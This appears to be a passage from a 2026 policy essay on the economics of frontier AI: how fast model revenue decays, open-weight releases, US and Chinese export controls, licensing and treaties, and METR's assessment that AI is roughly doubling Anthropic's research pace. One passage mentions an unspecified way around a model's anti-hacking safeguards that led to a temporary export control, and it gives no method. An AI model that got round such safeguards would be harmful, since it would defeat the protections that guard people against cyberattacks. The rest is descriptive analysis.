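The break-even example assumed that a model earns $500 million a month until a rival matches it. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the revenue of real models. They reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter for 358 model versions from 41 developers, from February 2024 to October 2026. They calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, and took capability scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

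They defined a frontier version as one in the top tenth for capability at launch, and found 62 that they could follow for at least half a year. They started the count in the fourth week to give customers time to adopt the new version. The median version lost half its share of revenue in the next 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20 weeks. After a year it had about 4% left.

Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Most of the rest went to the developer's own newer models, and price cuts made almost no difference. In the study's model of demand, a version that never changes loses share at the rate

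β × Σ *s*<sub>*j*</sub>*g*<sub>*j*</sub>

where β is how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is rival *j*'s share of the market and *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is how fast its capability is growing. If buyers don't care about extra capability, β is zero and an old model keeps its customers. This may be what happens in translation, where shares didn't decline at all. In role-play a frontier version took seven months to lose half its share, and in programming, nine weeks.

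A version can lose market share without losing revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's total revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of the year earned only 8% less than at the start. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly, and at that growth rate the version's revenue would have fallen 67–78%.

These rates can be applied to the invented model, which cost $3 billion. Suppose it starts at $500 million a month, its earnings decline steadily, and its developer withdraws it after 16 months, the median in the study:

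| Growth of the market | Fall in earnings after a year | Total earned in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | $1.8 billion |
| Same as the largest developers' revenue | 67–78% | $3.4–4.2 billion |
| Same as OpenRouter | 8% | $7.6 billion |

The developer recovers the cost of the model only if the market keeps growing. If growth stopped and rivals kept improving at the same pace, the developer would lose $1.2 billion and have a stronger reason to spend money on extending its lead.

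Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a developer's underlying ability, meaning whatever it carries over into its next models, loses 39–50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version. So as long as a developer keeps its methods to itself, publishing an old model's weights gives away only something that was about to lose most of its value.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. The data exclude big companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. The data also exclude developers' own chat apps, where old versions may disappear even faster because developers usually move everyone to the new model on launch day.

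### What investors did after R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares share prices around two Chinese releases. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured the change in closing prices over the days when commentators thought the market was reacting:

| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
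| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | −35.1% |

The overall drop was almost the same both times, but different companies suffered. R1 seemed to show that a frontier model needed far fewer chips than investors had thought, so they sold Nvidia shares. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for o1-preview. K3's price advantage was smaller because, although it cost less per token than the leading American models, it used a lot of tokens. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5.

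Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as one more supplier at roughly the existing price. That would be worst for companies whose main product is a similar model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the top open-weight model before K3. Alibaba also publishes strong models, but it has a cloud business and many other sources of revenue, and its shares hardly moved.

This is a plausible reading of two episodes, but Taboga doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect. The figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for other news. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and following a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. K3's weights weren't public yet, so Taboga can't separate the effect of a strong new rival from the effect of free weights.

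The fear behind the first sell-off has not come true so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, with nearly all of the drop in the last six months, but the number of tokens those models processed grew almost fortyfold. Taboga concludes that open weights mostly shift profits within the industry to whoever owns the computers, the software around the model or the customer relationship.

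### Can forcing companies to be open backfire?

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how open a developer would choose to be. An established developer sets a license fee and decides how much to publish. A second company, such as Cursor's maker, adapts the model and sells a product built on it. In the next period a rival developer appears, and the second company can switch to the rival's model.

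Openness has two effects on the established developer. It makes the model cheaper to adapt now, which increases use. It also gives the customer tools and knowledge that will make the rival's model easier to adopt later. Working against a switch is the customer's experience with the first model, which is partly wasted if it leaves. The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth:

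| Value of experience | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harvest | High | Full | No |
| Medium | Defend | High | Restricted | Yes |
| High | Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than in Defend | Yes |

Moonshot's terms for K3 look a bit like Harvest. The weights are open, the price is close to that of frontier models, and customers can easily switch when a better model appears.

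Suppose a government requires full openness from a developer that would have chosen Dominate. That developer was keeping its fee low to keep the customer and earn more later. Full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer will lose the customer even with a low fee, so it raises the fee to earn what it can now. The customer then does less to adapt the model, even though adapting it has become easier.

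Suppose, using invented numbers, that society gains $100 million in each of two periods without the rule. With the rule, the higher fee cuts the first period's gain to $70 million, and easier adaptation of the rival's model raises the second period's to $120 million. The total falls from $200 million to $190 million, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. If the second period's gain had risen to $140 million instead, the total would have been $210 million and the rule would have been worthwhile.

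Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. If the government pays part of the customer's bill, the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less.

The result is a warning about one kind of rule under particular conditions. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to a new model, and the ease of switching on OpenRouter suggests that many can. Real disclosure laws also require much less than full openness. The calculation leaves out misuse, and it treats the quality of the underlying models as fixed. It therefore omits the possibility that developers would spend less on building better models, which may be the biggest effect of a mandate.

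### Free to use, impossible to recall

Customers gain the most from open weights. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of using AI, adjusted for capability, falls about 70% a year, almost entirely because new models offer better value rather than because old ones get cheaper. They don't separate open models from closed ones, but open ones supply much of the competition. They also estimate that a new model takes about $3 of business from rivals for every $4 of benefit it gives buyers beyond what they pay. On that basis, the race gets too little investment, though the calculation leaves out safety.

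Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's internals, repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and train on its reasoning traces, which Google and others now hide for their own models. A user with a local copy isn't bound by a supplier's prices or refusals. Hugging Face needed that independence in July, when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

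The harms are harder to measure, and nobody can undo the release if they turn out to be serious. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training so that it would resist misuse without other protection. It also recommends that companies add their own guardrails, but a malicious user won't add them. Meta said the model had met its thresholds for severe risks, but it had not yet published its full evaluation report when it released the weights. This would matter less for a closed model, which the company could withdraw if the report revealed a problem.

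The harm a release does depends on what is already available. Muse Spark Open was weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, so it probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. Caution would have been most useful with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gave attackers something new because it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in the British government's hacking tests.

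Developers could compromise by publishing weights late. The typical frontier version has lost three-quarters of its market share after 20 weeks, so a developer that waits five months puts only the remaining quarter at risk. Researchers and small companies would still get a good model, and defenders would have time to prepare. Meta already does something like this by publishing an older model and selling a newer one. Moonshot waited only 11 days to publish K3's weights. A longer delay would cost Moonshot more than it costs Meta, because Moonshot needs other companies' chips while demand is at its peak.

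A delay also works only if nobody else publishes an equally good model in the meantime. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one before October 2026, so a delay by American developers, however long, would not have slowed the spread of these capabilities.

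## Government controls that raise the cost of copying

A developer can withhold only its own model weights. Governments have broader powers, which both the United States and China used in 2026. Most of their controls make matching a model more expensive without forbidding it. They limit who can buy or rent advanced chips, who can use the model, or which technology may leave the country.

### Limits on chips

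The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, though inconsistently. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it. BIS repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

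The administration also loosened its limits on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency no longer presumes it will refuse licenses for these sales and instead decides case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that the American market has enough of the chips, have an American third party test them, and guard against improper remote use. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

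A Chinese developer that couldn't buy chips could still rent them in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 treats large rentals much like sales. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

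"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s for each data center or linked group of data centers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same arithmetic speed, so a cluster that size would need a license. But 760 of them could complete V3's 2.8 million chip-hours in about five months. The rule therefore hinders frontier training much more than it hinders repeating what DeepSeek did in 2024.

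### Limits on access to models

The US government has been less consistent about models. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Jordan Mills, 2026), President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreigner, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

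Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

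*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats this reversal as a sign that such a control is hard to maintain while similar models are available elsewhere. That is probably right, but the reversal alone doesn't show that the control failed, because the government got the safeguards it wanted. The control did little to slow copying, since a copier could use another developer's model during the 18 days when nobody could distill the two models.

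Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, objects more generally that controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and supporters of encryption got around the rules by printing the code in a book. Chips are easier to control because they have to be physically shipped and come from very few factories. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

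The government has since relied on less formal pressure. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases.

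In August the Trump administration finished its testing framework, under which it asks companies to show the government powerful models before releasing them (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Start-ups can hardly plan for it while it remains unpublished.

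### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of exports that are banned or need a license. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data and of AI agents used in national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

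The ministries cited concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology (Chan Ho-Him, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day the ministries published the draft (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

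Under Beijing's draft export rules, a company would need a license to deploy a model abroad if the model contained restricted technology, but not to sell access to it through an API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after the draft came out.

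The exemption matters more for proliferation than the 23 new entries do. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The American government can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights, but the Chinese government can. If China removed the exemption, small developers and criminals everywhere would have to wait longer for a new free model.

### Did the chip controls widen the gap?

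The controls have inconvenienced Chinese developers. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3, and other companies rented chips abroad or smuggled them in. Those companies wouldn't have done so if they could have bought all the chips they wanted in China.

More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips still reached China, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, hundreds of times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, and expects Chinese companies to move their training back to China and serve customers from abroad.

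Chinese models haven't obviously fallen further behind, either. R1 appeared more than two years into the controls. Most estimates of the lag since then are between four and ten months, and there is no agreement about whether it is growing. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants the government to combine them with steady investment in domestic research.

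The controls have probably widened the gap in computing power, but there is no good estimate of how many months they added to Chinese companies' lag. Without the controls, those companies might have matched the leaders by now, or they might have spent the extra chips on serving customers. The leaks may mean that controls don't work, or that the United States has yet to try enforcing them properly.

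Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, looks ahead instead. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use. In its first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. In its second, the government stops smuggling, enforces the rental rule and withdraws the H200 licenses, which doubles the American advantage in 2027 from 6 to 12 times. By 2030 a lot depends on China's own chip factories:

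| American advantage in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, has argued that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner. If he is completely right, China's chip production would grow fast under strict controls and slowly under a deal, and the United States would have a fivefold advantage in computing power in 2030 either way. On these figures, strict controls would leave the United States no worse off in computing power even if the main argument against them is correct, though Nvidia would lose the sales. If he is wrong, strict controls would make a big difference to that advantage.

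These figures are projections, and they measure computing power rather than capability. The lag formula used for R1 roughly converts one to the other. If the leaders' effective compute grows 5-fold to 15-fold a year, widening the gap from 6-fold to 12-fold adds three to five months to the lag. The real effect could be smaller, because much of the installed computing power is used to serve customers rather than to train models.

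Both sides in the debate over chip controls have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic wants tighter controls that would deny chips to companies it competes with.

### Why old capabilities get cheap while the leaders stay ahead

Any control on chips has to contend with falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what falling costs do to leaders and followers. An amount of money *i* buys a certain number of computing operations, and those operations produce a model with performance *p*. The whole chain is

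*p* = *f*<sub>*a*</sub>(*f*<sub>*h*</sub>(*i*))

where *f*<sub>*h*</sub> turns dollars into operations and *f*<sub>*a*</sub> turns operations into performance. Better chips improve the first function and better algorithms the second.

This has two effects. Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Followers benefit from the access effect, but everyone, including the leaders, benefits from the performance effect.

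Suppose a capability costs $1 billion when it first appears, and costs then fall 4.2-fold a year. A leader keeps spending $1 billion on each new model:

| | Cost of the original capability | What the leader's new model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After 1.6 years | $100 million | $10 billion |
| After 3.2 years | $10 million | $100 billion |

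After 1.6 years, a company with $100 million can build the original model, but the leader's newest model is still just as far beyond its budget. In reality, leaders also raise their budgets. If those grow 3.5-fold a year, the recent trend in training costs, the leader spends $7.5 billion after 1.6 years on a model that would have cost $75 billion at the start.

So dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at a few rich companies and then spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can deal with the worst risks, at least for a time, by overseeing those companies. These companies can also use their stronger models to build defenses before weaker models become common. The researchers warn that these defenses may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers could have a lasting advantage.

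Followers catch up fully where performance has a ceiling. A program that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy can barely improve, so a bigger budget adds little. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a hospital that hasn't updated its software, may also have a ceiling.

The argument assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, but leaders keep some of theirs secret.

### How much time a control buys

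If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, an actor with budget *B* can afford a capability that first cost *C* after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years

This *g* differs from the one in the lag formula, which measured how fast the leaders' compute grows. With *g* at 4.2, a $1 billion capability comes within reach of a $10 million budget after 4.61 / 1.44 = 3.2 years. A control that triples the cost adds

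ln(3) / ln(4.2) = 0.77 years

or about nine months. The budget has dropped out of this second calculation, so rich and poor followers lose the same nine months.

The 4.2 is an assumption. Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, so the assumption also requires that better algorithms cut the necessary compute 2.8-fold a year, halving it every eight months. That is plausible, but there is no solid recent measurement for frontier models. The available evidence, most of it old, gives slightly lower figures:

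| Basis for *g* | *g* | Wait for a $10 million budget | Delay from tripling the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, 2020 to 2022 | 3.2 | 4.0 years | 11 months |
| Price of using AI at a fixed capability, 2024 to 2026 | 3.3 | 3.8 years | 11 months |
| An image classifier falling from $1,000 to $5, 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 | 3.5 years | 10 months |
| Assumption used here | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 9 months |
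| Invented case of much faster research | 10 | 2.0 years | 6 months |

The first and third rows use figures from Pilz and colleagues. The second uses the 70% annual fall that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenRouter prices, which are for running models rather than training them.

Followers' budgets also grow. If a follower's budget doubles every year, the cost falls 8.4-fold a year relative to that budget. The wait then shrinks from 3.2 years to 2.2, and tripling the cost adds only six months.

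A single increase in cost also delays a follower only once. To keep the capability permanently out of that follower's reach, a government would have to multiply the cost by another factor of 4.2 every year, and no chip control could do that for long.

Open weights shorten all these waits. A group with $10 million doesn't need to wait three years to train its own version if somebody publishes a comparable model after seven months. A chip control delays such a group only if it slows the richest developer willing to publish its weights. This is a reason to aim controls at Alibaba and Moonshot rather than at small buyers, who would not train a frontier model anyway.

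### RAND's account of when enforcement breaks down

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, also considers demand. Each actor weighs a capability's value to it against the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The government is willing to let only some of them have it, so it has to stop a growing number. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in policy, because stopping these actors may eventually take more resources than the government can sustain.

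Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose ten actors whom the government wants to stop would pay $1 billion for a capability, and each hundredfold fall in the price brings in ten times as many. The government can spend $500 million a year on enforcement. It can either watch every actor, at $5 million each, or use a method whose total cost grows only with the square root of their number:

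| | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Cost of watching each one | Cost of the slower-growing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | 10 | $50 million | $50 million |
| After 3.2 years | $10 million | 100 | $500 million | $158 million |
| After 6.4 years | $100,000 | 1,000 | $5 billion | $500 million |

Watching each actor uses up the budget after 3.2 years. Tripling the price of the capability would postpone that by nine months, while the enforcement method whose cost grows more slowly postpones it by more than three years. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement with slower-growing costs. The closest real example is probably checking a few chipmakers and large cloud providers, because their number doesn't rise every time another criminal group becomes interested. The November rule on rented chips is somewhat similar because it puts the duty on the suppliers.

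Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure isn't inevitable. But he expects export controls and cloud rules to contain capabilities only temporarily, and he wants governments to use that time to build defenses and address whatever else an attacker needs besides the model.

Making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and a place to work. A model that gives good advice about viruses doesn't supply these, and they may still be scarce when the model is free. Sytsma's argument is strongest here and weaker for hacking, where the attacker needs little more than a computer and a target with an unpatched flaw. Governments can't ration those, so the time gained by delaying copying has to go into fixing software.

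In Commey's model of release, restricting an AI model protects people less as attackers find substitutes more quickly, so wide release looks better by comparison. In many cases there is a rate of substitution above which release is the better policy, which Commey calls the proliferation-reversal threshold. But if casual attackers would do enough damage, or if it matters enough that release can't be undone, there is no such threshold, and restriction remains better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Governments that impose a control would do well to decide in advance what evidence would make them lift it.

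### Would licensing protect the leaders?

The United States has no general licensing law for frontier models, and its June order rules out requiring a license before release. Supporters of such a law usually want rules like those for new drugs, with tests before a company may train or sell a powerful model. The main objection is that licensing would entrench the few companies that can already afford to comply, while delaying the spread of capabilities by only a few years.

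The first half of the objection depends a lot on who has to comply. Suppose a license costs $20 million in tests and paperwork. That is less than 1% of a $3 billion project but 20% of a $100 million one. Lawmakers can exempt the smaller project by requiring a license only above a certain training cost, say $100 million. But at the assumed rate, a capability that cost $1 billion to train would fall below that threshold in 1.6 years. To keep covering the capability, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold until it applied to start-ups and then universities.

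A sensible approach is to keep the licensing threshold near the frontier, raising it as capabilities advance. Licensing would then cover only the handful of companies where new dangers appear first, and small companies could build what the leaders had a couple of years earlier without a license. This means accepting that licensing only delays the spread of each capability.

Such a license could still protect its holders in other ways. Officials who decide who may use the best models also decide who can compete with the developers of those models, and leading companies know how to lobby. Pilz and colleagues note that early leaders can keep their position through economies of scale and network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) even after followers match their technology. The problem is worst when the licensing rules are unpublished, because only companies already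 talking to the government know them. Publishing the criteria and setting a deadline for officials to answer applicants would help.

The value of a few years' delay depends on how people use it. In Commey's calculation, a seven-month head start was usually enough for fast defenders but not for slow ones. Two or three years would be a lot of time to patch hospital software or set up screening for synthetic DNA orders. If nobody does that work, the delay mostly helps companies that face less competition in the meantime.

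Jurisdiction also limits government controls, since an American licensing requirement can't bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. According to a Hoover Institution paper, countries can regulate how people use AI, in hiring or lending for example, but frontier development is much harder to control because it happens all over the world.

### A treaty based on chips

This is why some people want an international agreement. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on ways to verify an agreement.

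Most proposals start with chips because inspectors can count them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments track the location of AI chips, stop smugglers, keep dangerous weights away from rogue actors, and prevent those actors from using dangerous capabilities through other people's systems. It also predicts that rival states will have an incentive to accept verification, since openness about their projects makes sabotage or a preemptive attack less likely. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and deploy frontier models.

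Nuclear arms control, the usual comparison, is only partly encouraging. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections a year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets would accept three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the hardest kind to detect from outside. An AI treaty might similarly limit the largest data centers but leave out research on algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

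AI is also harder to give up than most weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that chemical weapons are unreliable and often militarily ineffective, and that nuclear weapons have little economic use. AI is valuable for both war and business, and leading in it brings prestige rather than shame. As existing capabilities become cheaper to match, more parties would also have to agree to give them up.

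NIPP, a security research institute, thinks an agreement would restrain the United States more than China, which it accuses of taking the benefits of past trade deals while avoiding the obligations. Counting chips would partly address this concern because it doesn't depend on Chinese courts or on anyone's word. But inspectors would need access to the buildings, and the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that reached China suggest that it would be hard to track every chip.

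In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) starts from the opposite worry, that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI development, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal that slows both countries. Rhodium notes that people who favor slowing frontier AI development in the United States face a related problem, because the country can accept going slower only if China does too. If the threat relied on chip controls, it would weaken as China made more of its own chips, so the plan would work better in 2027 than in 2030.

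The two countries do share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from everyone else. *How powerful AI gets cheap* suggests that they could discuss this privately even if relations were as bad as in the Cold War. Its greatest uncertainty is whether officials would move fast enough, but it predicts that they would restrict access once somebody demonstrates a strategically important capability. The American government reacted within days to the flaw in Fable's safeguards, but it acted alone, with an order against all foreigners, including those in allied countries.

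Even a treaty that everyone obeyed would weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose it capped training runs at a fixed number of operations. Cheaper chips wouldn't let developers achieve more under the cap, but better algorithms would. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a capability that initially needs ten times the permitted amount can be reached within the cap after 2.2 years. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, each time asking companies to give up work that had been allowed the year before.

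## Anthropic's faster research and the evidence it withheld

A cap on computing power limits AI developers less as algorithms improve, and AI now seems to be speeding up that improvement at Anthropic. On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, being six months behind Anthropic means about the same gap in ability as being a year behind used to.

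METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it contained confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." As a result, the public can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. *Twice as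 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to test them itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
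| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row's range is wider because METR also varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So a speed-up of 1.1 is hard to rule out on the public evidence alone. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of two, partly because of evidence Anthropic wouldn't let them publish.

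METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they partly explain the apparent doubling. Separately, Anthropic's actual progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would also make the later increase look larger.

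Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change look more likely.

All of this concerns "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

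### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, this implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

The published support for that guess is mostly anecdotal. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as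 they did from 2021 to 2025.

Those figures are much larger than two, but they may be compatible with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Compute hasn't sped up, so methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
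2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the improvement. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the improvement, which gives four to nine times for the work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is about ten times.

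The growth rates used earlier for the lag formula give a similar answer. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, methods must improve

2 + ln(5) / ln(3) ≈ 3.5 times

as fast for overall progress to double, and researchers must work about 12 times as fast.

Other conversions give very different results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work would double progress. It also quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate, which it interprets as requiring a speed-up of about fortyfold. Staff who work 12 times faster should have more than doubled Anthropic's pace if the first figure is right, but fallen well short of doubling it if the second is. The polls therefore couldn't settle the question even if staff had judged their own speed accurately, and people tend to be bad at that.

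METR's understanding is that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

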